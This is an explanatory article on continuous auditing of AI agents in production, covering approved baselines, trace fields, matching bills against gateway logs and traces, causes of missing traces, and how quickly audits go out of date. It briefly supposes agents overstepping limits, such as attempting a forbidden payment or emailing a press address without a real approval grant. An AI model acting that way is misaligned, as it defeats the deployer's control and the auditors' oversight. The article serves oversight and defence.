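# Continuous auditing of AI systems in production: detecting unapproved model changes, wider permissions and unusual tool use

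## What is a continuous audit of an AI system?

A continuous audit of an AI system is a frequent, automated check of production evidence against stated criteria, whose results an auditor can rely on. Production evidence means the records created while the system does real work: configuration, access grants, test results, bills and traces. A trace is the linked record of one task, covering model calls, tool calls, any approvals and the result.

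Most of the systems discussed here are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function or outside service that the system can call, for example to read a file or send a payment. Usually, a provider supplies the model or AI system and a separate deployer uses it in its own work. Either can change the system after an auditor examines it, and the deployer does not always learn what the provider has changed.

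### What makes a check an audit

The usual definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit, in the wording of the final draft, as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and using it to determine how far the subject meets the audit criteria. The guidelines cover audits of how an organisation manages matters such as quality or information security, but they can be used for other subjects if the auditors have the competence those subjects need.

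Criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or an organisation's own policy. A machine can test them only if they are exact, and inexact criteria cause trouble for human auditors too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for the American criminal justice system, in which the two sides used the same data but different criteria for fairness. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores satisfied a different measure of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group.

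An auditor can be independent without coming from outside the organisation. ISO recognises internal audits, audits by a customer or another interested party, and audits by independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators. However, auditors further from the system tend to have less access to it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an organisation's own teams may see everything inside a system, while outside researchers can often only send inputs and study the outputs.

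Monitoring is an operator's observation of its own system. It need not be independent or tied to audit criteria. An engineer who watches error rates is monitoring, and so is a security team that reads an agent's logs after a complaint. A continuous audit can use the same logs, but it also requires a criterion written down beforehand, a threshold that the operator cannot quietly loosen, evidence that an auditor can re-examine, and a person with the duty to reach a conclusion.

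A point-in-time audit reaches a conclusion about the system on the date, or over the period, that the auditors examined. It can be thorough, since auditors can interview staff, read design documents and test the system on difficult cases, but its conclusion is not updated when the system changes. A continuous audit repeats the parts of this work that can be automated, perhaps every hour or at every new release. If it detects a relevant change, the auditors may start an event-triggered re-audit, a new examination prompted by that change rather than by a schedule.

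### From telephone bills to AI

Continuous auditing began in accounting. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), Groomer and Murthy proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code in an application that capture information of interest to an auditor as the program runs. They demonstrated the modules on a relational database and added an interface for the auditor to read the results.

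In the same year, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) described a method for auditing large database systems. The paper came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Miklos Vasarhelyi and F. B. Halper set out the method in an accounting journal in 1991, and *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explained how it worked.

The Bell system began by copying key management reports rather than running code inside the audited system, because probes can slow down a large operational system. It sent the copies over a data network to a separate audit workstation and loaded the figures into a database there. Vasarhelyi called figures taken directly from the reports metrics, such as the number of bills due to go out or the number held back by a serious data error. The workstation compared each metric with a standard and raised an alarm when the metric exceeded it.

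Further tests, which he called analytics, checked the relations between metrics. For example, in billing, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus the value of records that failed the data checks, plus or minus the change in the value of retained invoices. Such a relation can fail even when each figure looks normal on its own.

Vasarhelyi wanted alarms at several levels. The lowest concerned faults in the audit system itself, others went to operating managers or called in the auditor, and the highest warned top management of a serious crisis. Tests that auditors had run once a year could then run daily, and the auditor would step in only for exceptions. He acknowledged that such a system would probably cost more to set up than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set alarm thresholds. A deployer with a new agent has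 much the same problem, since it has no history of the agent's ordinary work.

Vasarhelyi also distinguished auditing from monitoring by timing. He described monitoring as constant measurement against standards that lets management intervene close to the event, and auditing as a review of past events. On that view, even a daily audit may report on a payment that has already left the bank, and stopping the payment requires a control inside the system.

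Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, found no earlier work that explicitly connected this accounting tradition to the auditing of AI. They defined the combination as an electronic tool that supports auditors by checking an AI system automatically, without interruption and almost in real time, against the norms and standards that apply to it. They expected it to suit internal auditors best, because it needs ongoing access to the system. They also saw a risk that the automated auditor would need its own auditor, which would need another in turn, and recommended keeping such tools simple and transparent.

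The review of existing tools by Minkkinen and colleagues is now dated, but it shows how little there was to build on. It scored 35 publications, each presenting a tool or a framework, on six features: data collection, automation, predetermined criteria, legal requirements, real-time operation and regular repetition. Seven publications had five or six of the features, ten had three or four, and 18 had two or fewer. Regular repetition, which a continuous audit needs, was the rarest. The scores are based on what the publications described, not on trials of the tools. Many of the 35 dealt with fairness or ethical guidance. One high-scoring publication, by Pasquier and colleagues, came closer to detecting unapproved changes. It presented a way to track information flows in cloud infrastructure to catch malicious activity and unauthorised modifications.

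Vadlamani and colleagues have since proposed a statistical approach in a position paper. The auditor states a property that should hold, such as a limit on unsafe outputs, and keeps estimating the risk that the deployed system violates it. This approach fits some criteria better than others. An auditor has to estimate whether an agent makes more errors than it did last month, but can look up whether it holds a payment permission that nobody approved.

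### The parts that can change

In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) compare an agent to a live service that depends on a changing set of other components, so it can degrade even if no user has touched it. Its users may still see it as a finished product, like a spreadsheet. Levy and Berger report a case from the legal department of a major aerospace company, where an agent that staff had built began to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would detect a failure and who would receive the warning, nobody could answer.

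The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A provider can replace the weights without changing the name that the deployer requests, so the served model, the one that answers the request, may differ from what the name suggests. Even when the weights stay the same, responses can change with the settings of the serving software that runs the model, such as its numerical precision.

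Instructions are the text that defines the model's job. Staff edit them, and some agents also write notes for their own later use, which then work much like instructions. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents that operate research instruments, recommends reviewed and versioned releases partly so that unreviewed extensions and agent-written memories cannot change the system's behaviour unnoticed. Data sources are the documents and databases that an agent reads. Their contents may change daily in normal use, so an approval will usually cover the source and not each record in it. Even so, *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in data, new weights and new prompt templates as causes of changes in a system's outputs.

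An agent can gain or lose tools, and an existing tool can behave differently after the owner of an outside service changes it. Permissions determine what the agent may reach or do through its tools, and an administrator can widen them without adding a tool. The last part is the safety checks, which are tests or filters meant to pass, block or report a defined kind of behaviour. Somebody can loosen a filter or switch off a test without changing anything else.

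To notice such changes, an auditor needs a baseline, which is a dated record of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and safety checks that someone with authority approved. The traces must contain information that can be compared with this baseline. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a trace should at minimum identify the versions of the model, the prompt, the software around each tool and the policy in force.

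Levy and Berger propose something close to a baseline. It consists of a dependency map, which lists what an agent needs to run, and a "readiness contract", which states the minimum conditions under which the agent counts as operational. Their prototype auditor, itself built on a language model, reached the expected decision in all six scenarios they tried. They wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and they make no claim about how many real failures it would detect. An approved audit baseline also has to set an upper limit on an agent's permissions, whereas their permission check tests only whether the access the agent requires is still active. An agent that had gained a payment permission on top of its old ones would pass that check.

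### A purchasing agent and its approved baseline

An imaginary company uses an agent to help its buyers. The agent reads supplier and price records, compares offers and recommends purchases. It is not allowed to pay for anything. The company approved the agent with one model version, one set of instructions and four tools.

| Part | Approved on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model | Version A from one provider, with recorded serving settings |
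| Instructions | Version 1: compare offers and recommend purchases |
| Data sources | Supplier register and price list |
| Tools | Read suppliers; read prices; write a recommendation; send internal mail |
| Permissions | Read both data sources; write recommendations; send mail to company addresses; no payments |
| Safety checks | The agent declines a test request to pay; a filter blocks mail to outside addresses |
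| Human decision | A buyer accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation |

Tools and permissions need separate lines because permissions can change when the tools don't. If an administrator removes the rule that limits the mail tool to company addresses, the agent still has the same four tools under the same names, but it can now email suppliers.

Six signals can point to a departure from this baseline, or to a gap in the evidence about it:

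- A changed model means that the served model is no longer version A, even if the agent still requests it by the same name.
- A new tool or permission means that the agent can do something outside the approved list, such as send a payment or write to a supplier.
- Unusual tool use means that the agent calls its approved tools in amounts, orders or combinations that do not fit its ordinary work, for example by reading the entire supplier register to price one box of paper.
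- A missing trace means that a result exists, such as a recommendation in a buyer's queue, without a complete record of the task that produced it.
- A failed safety check means that a test or filter did not give the required result, as when the agent tries to carry out the test payment.
- A repeated override means that buyers keep rejecting, reversing or replacing the agent's recommendations, perhaps always for the same kind of purchase.

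Each of these begins as an alert, which is only an automated signal. A finding is a conclusion, supported by evidence, that the system did not meet a criterion. Suppose a manager approves a new model version on Friday, but a clerk does not update the baseline until Monday. The weekend alerts are correct, but the cause is a late record, not an unapproved model. For a model version or a tool, the auditor can compare the alert with a line in the table. The table does not give a normal number of price lookups or a normal rejection rate, so the company has to observe the agent at work before it can define what is unusual.

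## How soon does a point-in-time audit go out of date?

A point-in-time audit goes out of date as soon as the system changes in a way that affects the audit's conclusion. That may happen within a week or not for several years, so no fixed period is right for every system. Regulators still have to choose one, and they often choose a year, as New York City did for bias audits of automated hiring tools. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of what can happen in that time. One repeated an audit of commercial language models after a year, and the other examined five years of records from a public employment agency.

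### The same audit a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested language models acting as venture capitalists. Each request gave a short pitch for a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied. Facchini combined 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 resulting founders 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

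The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. On 14 September 2026, Facchini audited six models, including one from a fifth provider, Anthropic. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches. The three rounds used 248,400 calls in total.

By the second round, Facchini could no longer access three of the original four models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, the hosting company Facchini had used for DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn the model from that access path. All three changes happened between 14 May and 1 June 2026, less than nine months after the audit.

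OpenAI still offered the fourth model, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, which is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Facchini sent it the same prompts as in 2025 and compared nine effects. These were the advantages of an elite university and of being a woman, five differences between origins, and two between countries of study. A joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005, so a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 trials if nothing had changed.

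The elite-education premium, which is the extra money the model offered to founders from elite universities, fell from about €17,000 to about €13,000 per founder. As measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, it fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium for French names, which was d = 0.30 in 2025, had disappeared. An investment fund that used GPT-4.1 throughout could have ended up with incorrect audit figures without changing its own software.

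The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any single effect. Each of the nine tests could produce a false alarm, so Facchini applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. This stricter analysis also treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations, because a model may react to one particular name. No single effect was statistically significant in this analysis. The corrected p-value was 0.585 for the elite premium and 0.131 for French names.

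The cause of the change is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it serves the model or put different weights behind the same name, and Facchini could not tell which from the outputs. The 2025 run did not log which model answered, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The claim that GPT-4.1 answered the 2025 requests therefore depends on the code that sent them.

Random variation is another possible explanation, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Facchini's October round allows a partial check: GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as five weeks earlier in September, so the shift over the year was about ten times the shift over five weeks. But for the advantage of women and two of the origin effects, the yearly change was no more than twice the five-week change, so random variation could explain it.

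Some newer models were much less steady. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, although this change did not pass the stricter test. Within the September run alone, it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and could not say how much of this was noise. For a model that unsteady, a single audit gives a poor estimate of the effect even on the day it is done.

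One result supports periodic audits, because an auditor who concluded in 2025 that models of this kind favour founders from elite universities would still have been right a year later. In all 16 model runs on the original pitch, these founders received more money, with effect sizes (d) between 0.17 and 0.88. Across the six models and six pitches tested in October 2026, the premium passed the stricter test in 33 of 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

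The size and form of the premium were less stable. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite founders about 30,000 euros more than others when it funded both. Its successor reduced that difference to about 9,000 euros, but the gap in funding rates between elite founders and others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini tested the two versions 12 months apart, so the time between tests may explain part of the change.

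Facchini's explanation for this pattern is that models from different providers learn from similar data, so they share a bias that survives a change of version. The audit evidence covers only one version, and the provider decides how long that version lasts. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a whole class of models, or requiring providers to keep versions stable and identify the version behind every response. The explanation is plausible, but Facchini developed it after seeing the data from the first two rounds, so it has not been independently tested.

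### How much warning a deployer gets

A deployer could plan its audits around model changes if providers announced them early enough. Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and found no notice period of a year or more. The table adds examples from the providers' own pages.

| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | Notice given in practice |
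|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5: 6 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; 1 month for others | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 61 days |
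| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects to another model | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date only |

Facchini could compare the stated and actual notice of retirement for two of the audited models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. Both providers gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's published list of retirements confirms the shorter notice for GPT-4.1, with an announcement on 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given in this case.

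Two cases are too few to show that providers usually miss their own deadlines. The same OpenAI list gives GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the full six months. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, every retirement with a fixed date comes at least 60 days after its announcement. Sixty days is still a short time to choose a replacement, test it and arrange a new audit. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's full name, so annual audits could have covered it for at most one cycle.

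Deployers who use a model through a cloud company may face different retirement dates. Anthropic warns that Amazon and Google set their own schedules for its models. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models launched since 7 September 2026 and 45 days for the rest. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on the service after launch. This is a minimum lifetime, not a notice period, so an auditor who checks a model in its tenth month can count on only two more months of availability.

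Retirement is also the easiest change to notice, since requests to the old model eventually fail. After other changes, requests to the same model name still succeed. On 8 October 2026 Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after the older model's release and less than four weeks after Facchini had audited it. Facchini notes that Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. The new filter could make an earlier audit of the model's refusals obsolete. OpenAI's infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output, according to its documentation.

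None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model. The review covered only public documents, so large customers may have negotiated better terms.

### Five years at an employment agency

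An audit result can become outdated even if nobody is known to have changed the software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the job placement service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The service's analysts take vacancies from employers, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist from which the employer makes the final choice.

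The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell calculated the share of women and of men who were shortlisted each year. The men's rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than the women's in 2017, but only about 1.3 points higher by 2022. A one-time audit in 2017 would have found a much larger disparity than one in 2022, and neither would have shown which way the gap was moving.

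Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Galdón-Clavell suggests that applications may have grown faster than vacancies, and says the data cannot show whether the process became fairer. The overall decline does not explain the whole change in the gap, since halving both rates would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points. However, the mix of candidates and vacancies may also have changed, and 24% of the records do not state the candidate's gender.

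Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of a deliberate attempt to close the gap. Changes could still have gone unnoticed, because neither the agency nor the audit team could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. If the cause was the job market, comparing the system with an approved baseline would have raised no alert, since every approved part would still have been in place. Only repeated measurement of the outcomes could have revealed the trend.

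### A simple model of expiry

If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the probability that an audit still describes the system after t years is e^(−rt). This follows from dividing the t years into n short steps. The chance of a change in any one step is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in all n steps is about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the steps become shorter.

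With two relevant changes a year (r = 2), the probability that the audited version is still in use after one year is exp(−2), or 13.5%. It drops to one half after about 18 weeks. A deployer may care more about how often its system matches its latest audit. If auditors return every T years, the audited version is in use for an average share of (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT) of the time between audits. At r = 2, this is 43% for annual audits and 79% for quarterly ones.

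| Relevant changes a year | Audit still valid after one year | Time covered by annual audits | Time covered by quarterly audits | Time covered by monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 43% | 79% | 92% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 63% | 85% |

The rate of two is only illustrative, but Facchini's sample allows a rough check. If the changed behaviour of GPT-4.1 counts as an expiry, all four audits expired within a year. Under the probability model, the chance of that outcome is 56% at r = 2 and 16% at r = 1, so four cases are too few to tell which rate is right. An agent also has parts other than its model that can change, and the rates of independent changes add up. If the purchasing agent described earlier gets a new model about once a year and a new tool or permission about once a year, it has r = 2 before counting any edits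 to its instructions.

The calculation assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any time of year. In practice they often cluster, because a deployer that switches to a new model will often rewrite the instructions in the same week. Clustering helps an audit stay current for longer, because the same number of changes leaves longer quiet periods between them. Model retirements are not random either, and a deployer that knows the date can book an audit for the following week. The calculation also assumes that audits are instantaneous and that nobody reverses a change. It leaves out gradual shifts like the one in Barcelona, which have no single date.

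The most doubtful assumption is that one relevant change invalidates the entire audit. A new mail permission, for example, does not invalidate a finding that the purchasing agent compares prices correctly. Giving each conclusion its own rate, based only on the changes that could overturn it, is more accurate. In Facchini's data, this rate was close to zero for the conclusion that language models favour elite founders, but much higher for the exact size of the premium in one model.

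By the same reasoning, the benefit of re-auditing after detected changes depends heavily on how many changes the continuous checks catch. Suppose that audits happen only when an automated check detects a relevant change, that the check catches every such change, and that each re-audit is complete two weeks after the change. At r = 2, the latest audit then describes the system 93% of the time with fewer than two audits a year, compared with 79% for quarterly audits. If the check misses half of the changes, the share falls to 48%, with about one audit a year. That is hardly better than the 43% that an annual audit achieves without automated checks.

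### What frequent checks do not replace

Measuring more often does not help if the criterion is poorly chosen. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A daily automated check of those overall figures could have run for five years and found little to report.

Galdón-Clavell broke the figures down and found disparities. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached a shortlist against 11.9% of men, while for part-time jobs the two rates were almost equal. Among jobs paying between 15,000 and 24,000 euros, the rates were 7.4% and 9.5%. The records contain no information on qualifications or experience, so these differences do not prove discrimination, but they show where to look for it. Similarly, for DeepSeek's models, a check on the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded an improvement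 with the new model, although the gap in who received funding had widened.

Periodic audits can also find risks that nobody had listed. Galdón-Clavell compared the agency's candidates with Barcelona's labour force and found that people aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of the labour force, did not appear in the data. An automated comparison of shortlisting rates would have missed this, because a group with no candidates has no rate. Someone had to think of using outside statistics. The audit could not establish whether these people had never registered, whether searches or employers' requirements had excluded them, or whether someone had removed them from the dataset.

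Examining the design can reveal gaps in the evidence. Galdón-Clavell traced the hiring process through seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so, which keywords they searched for, or why they left a person off a shortlist. Automated checks work from records, so an auditor has to notice that these are missing and ask the agency to start keeping them.

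Auditors can learn things from interviews that staff would never write in a log. In the purchasing agent example, the records might show that buyers accept 98% of the agent's recommendations. The recommendations could be excellent, or the buyers could be short of time and approving whatever appears on the screen. An auditor might find out which by spending an hour in the purchasing office. Staff may also mention that they paste supplier emails into the agent's requests, a data source that the approved baseline does not list.

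Funding terms limited the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so it did not assess the privacy and governance risks identified at the start. The paper came out in August 2026, almost four years after the records ended in September 2022, and the hiring process may have changed again by then.

Galdón-Clavell recommends adding continuous evaluation to independent audits, partly because it would give the next auditor a long series of measurements to work from. An audit can also show what to monitor. The Barcelona audit found a disparity in full-time jobs, so the agency could track that disparity every month and call the auditors back if it passes a set threshold.

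## What must be recorded, and what does a missing trace show?

An auditor needs a trace of every task that shows which model, instructions, tools and permissions the agent used, so that the agent can be compared with its approved baseline. If a trace is missing, the auditor can't tell whether that task met the criteria. The cause may be harmless, such as a slow network, or it may be a part of the system that nobody approved.

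### The fields of a trace

Each field answers a question that the auditor would otherwise have to put to the staff, who may not know.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time of each step | What happened in which order, and which approvals were in force? |
| Requested and served model | Did the approved model answer? |
| Instruction version | Which text defined the agent's job? |
| Tool definition version | What did the model know about each tool and its options? |
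| Arguments | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? |
| Identity and permission used | For whom did the agent act, and which grant of access allowed it? |
| Approval | Who agreed to the action, when, and to which details? |
| Safety-check result | Which tests or filters ran, and what was the result? |
| Outcome | What happened in the end? |

A trace also needs identifiers that connect its steps to each other and to records kept elsewhere.

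A label such as "version 1" is weak evidence of which instructions the agent used, because staff can edit the text and forget to change the label. A hash, a short value computed from the text, is better evidence because in practice any edit changes it. If the trace contains the hash of the instructions the agent used, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the approved text.

Logs can easily omit a tool call's arguments. The tool's name shows that the purchasing agent sent mail, but only the recipient's address shows whether the mail stayed inside the company. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out this omission in a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

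The approval field can also be misleading. Zhao describes an imaginary firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The approval must be a grant from the firm's authorisation server, the system that issues permissions, and must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server never issued a grant, so the email broke the policy. The approval field should therefore point to a record in the system that issues permissions, although even a proper grant does not show what the approver understood.

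*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance that a system should record each event when it happens, rather than reconstruct the record at the end of the task. If the record is left until the end, an agent that crashes halfway may never produce it.

### What developers log

Many developers of AI software log little that an auditor could use. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), by Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, examined 85 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub that used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. The researchers extracted 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a random sample of 340.

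About 73% of the sampled statements recorded no metric, only debugging messages and other general information. Another 14% recorded training settings, 5% the model's performance and 4% its weights. Foalem and colleagues found no logging of fairness, privacy or explainability metrics, even though the projects used libraries that can compute them. They proposed a list of metrics to log, such as differences in results between demographic groups, and asked 2,735 contributors to the projects for their views. Only 22 replied, most of them researchers, so the survey only weakly supports the list.

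The study also predates most work on agents and examined code, not the logs of running systems. Its metrics would help an auditor judge a model's fairness over thousands of decisions, but not identify which permission an agent used at a given time.

The closest thing to a common trace format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records that software keeps of its own operation. Its AI conventions divide a trace into spans, each a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from a coding assistant, in which a span for the whole run contains one span for each model call and one for each tool call.

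The conventions cover some of the auditor's fields well. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded, although the second is only recommended, as is the identifier of each response. A company has to switch on the recording of instructions and tool definitions. It also has to switch on the recording of tool calls' arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers. For agent runs and tool calls, neither document lists a field for the permission used or a person's approval, so a company would have to add its own.

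With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a company could usually tell which model its agent had requested, but not where the agent had sent an email. OpenTelemetry leaves out such content by default because it may be sensitive and expensive to store.

The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's site, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. By 21 August, that repository had no official release and the conventions' status was still "Development". Version 1.37 replaced the field that identified the AI system with a new field for the provider, according to a version history compiled by the database company Greptime (2026). After such an upgrade, a check that looks for the old field finds nothing, although the agent has not changed, so it is sensible to record the version of the conventions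 in the baseline as well.

### Matching records from different parties

An auditor who looks only at the trace store cannot see what is missing from it. But a model call usually leaves records elsewhere too. The provider charges for it, and many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a server that controls and counts them. Suppose the records for the purchasing agent show these totals for one day:

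| Record | Who keeps it | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised bill | The model provider | 10,050 |
| Gateway log | The company's network team | 10,000 |
| Trace store | The team that runs the agent | 9,940 |

Sixty of the billed calls passed through the gateway but have no trace, and another fifty did not pass through it. If those fifty also left no trace, 110 billed calls are untraced.

This reading assumes that every traced call is in the gateway log and every call in the gateway log is on the bill. To test this, the auditor matches individual calls by the identifier the provider returns with each response, which the gateway and the trace must both store. The auditor looks up every gateway identifier in the trace store and every trace identifier in the gateway log, then compares the gateway log with the bill in the same way. The auditor cannot match calls against a bill that gives only totals,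 so the company needs an itemised export from the provider.

Zhao recommends matching in both directions, as auditors of accounts do. Starting from the gateway log shows which calls have no trace. Starting from the trace store shows which traces have no call at the gateway. The two results are related:

calls without a trace = (gateway total − trace total) + traces without a gateway call

Suppose 30 of the 50 calls that bypassed the gateway did leave traces. Then only 9,910 of the traces belong to gateway calls, so 90 gateway calls lack a trace, not 60, even though the three totals are the same in both cases.

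Equal totals can hide missing traces. Suppose the gateway logged calls A, B, C and D, and the trace store holds traces for A, B, B and E. A daily check of the totals would find four records in each and report no problem, even though C and D have no trace, B has two, and E never passed through the gateway.

The bill covers only one provider, so a call to another provider's model appears on a different bill, and a call to a model on the company's own computers may not appear on any. The bill also doesn't list tool calls, so the auditor needs records from the systems that the tools act on, such as the mail server's list of sent messages or the bank's list of payments.

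*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of matching on coding agents. An agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, normally writes the record of the run. The researchers kept a second record of these messages outside the harness and compared the two. They removed, changed or added one item in each of 66 harness records, and the comparison detected 64 of these alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

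There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, a system with 10,000 records a day would have about 350 false alarms daily. The agents also worked in a controlled environment, on tasks lasting at most seven minutes. Matching records would be harder in a production system with several providers and delayed records.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, records from 19 of 28 runs in one set lacked tool calls that the model had requested. Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had the second record. Of all 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and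 nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Why a trace is missing

Each of the common causes tends to leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: the system deliberately keeps only some traces | Gaps spread evenly over the day, at a steady rate | The sampling setting, and a note of each decision to drop a trace |
| Outage: the trace store or the link to it failed | All gaps in one period | Error logs, and test records missing from the same period |
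| Delayed delivery: the traces have not arrived yet | Gaps mostly among the latest calls | The traces turn up later, with an arrival time well after the event |
| New unlogged path: calls come from software that sends no traces | Gaps that begin on one date and share an access key or application | The provider's list of calls by key, and the record of recent software changes |
| Deletion: the traces existed, but someone or something removed them | Earlier counts higher than the present one | Gaps in sequence numbers, and the storage system's log of deletions |

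In the example, the auditor can test some of these causes with simple arithmetic. If the company kept a random 99% of traces, about 100 of the 10,000 would be missing, with a standard deviation of about 10. Only 60 are missing, which is four standard deviations fewer, so sampling at this rate is an unlikely explanation. An outage fits better if the missing traces are close together in time. At 10,000 calls a day, or about seven a minute, a nine-minute outage would lose about 60 traces.

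Delay is the easiest cause to rule out, since the auditor can count again the next day. Companies also close their daily records at different hours, so a call made just before midnight may appear in Monday's gateway log and on Tuesday's bill. Matching calls by identifier over a slightly longer period removes most of these differences.

The fifty calls outside the gateway need a separate explanation. If they all used an access key that is missing from the baseline, a new application or a test script may have made them. If they used the agent's own key, the agent has a route to the model that the company's controls do not cover.

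Deletion is not necessarily deliberate wrongdoing, because most companies delete old logs automatically. Zhao's imaginary firm lost an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving to new storage. The auditor found no recorded grant for an email from that hour, and could not tell whether the grant had never existed or had been lost with the log. Under Zhao's rule, the auditor marks the email "undecidable" rather than a violation, and reports the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

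A single email with no matching grant disproves the claim that every email had approval, provided that the log of grants is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records. So the sixty missing traces do not prove that the purchasing agent did anything wrong that day, but they prevent the auditor from confirming that it did nothing wrong.

### Sequence numbers, test records and hash chains

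Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect a lost trace. The gateway gives each call the next number before sending it on, and the trace carries the same number. If the trace store holds 4,101, 4,102 and 4,104, then 4,103 is late or lost. If the latest trace is lost, the gap doesn't show until a later one arrives, and calls that never reach the gateway get no number.

Test records show whether the recording works. Every five minutes, for example, a program sends a harmless request along the agent's normal route, and a second program checks that a complete trace arrives. At least one test would fail during a nine-minute outage. Scattered losses are harder to catch. If each trace has a 0.6% chance of disappearing, as in the example, the probability of losing at least one of the day's 288 test traces is 1 − 0.994^288, or about 82%. The tests cover only the routes they use.

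A hash chain protects records after they have been written. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, uses one that works as follows:

1. The system gives each new record the next sequence number.
2. It copies the hash of the previous record into the new one.
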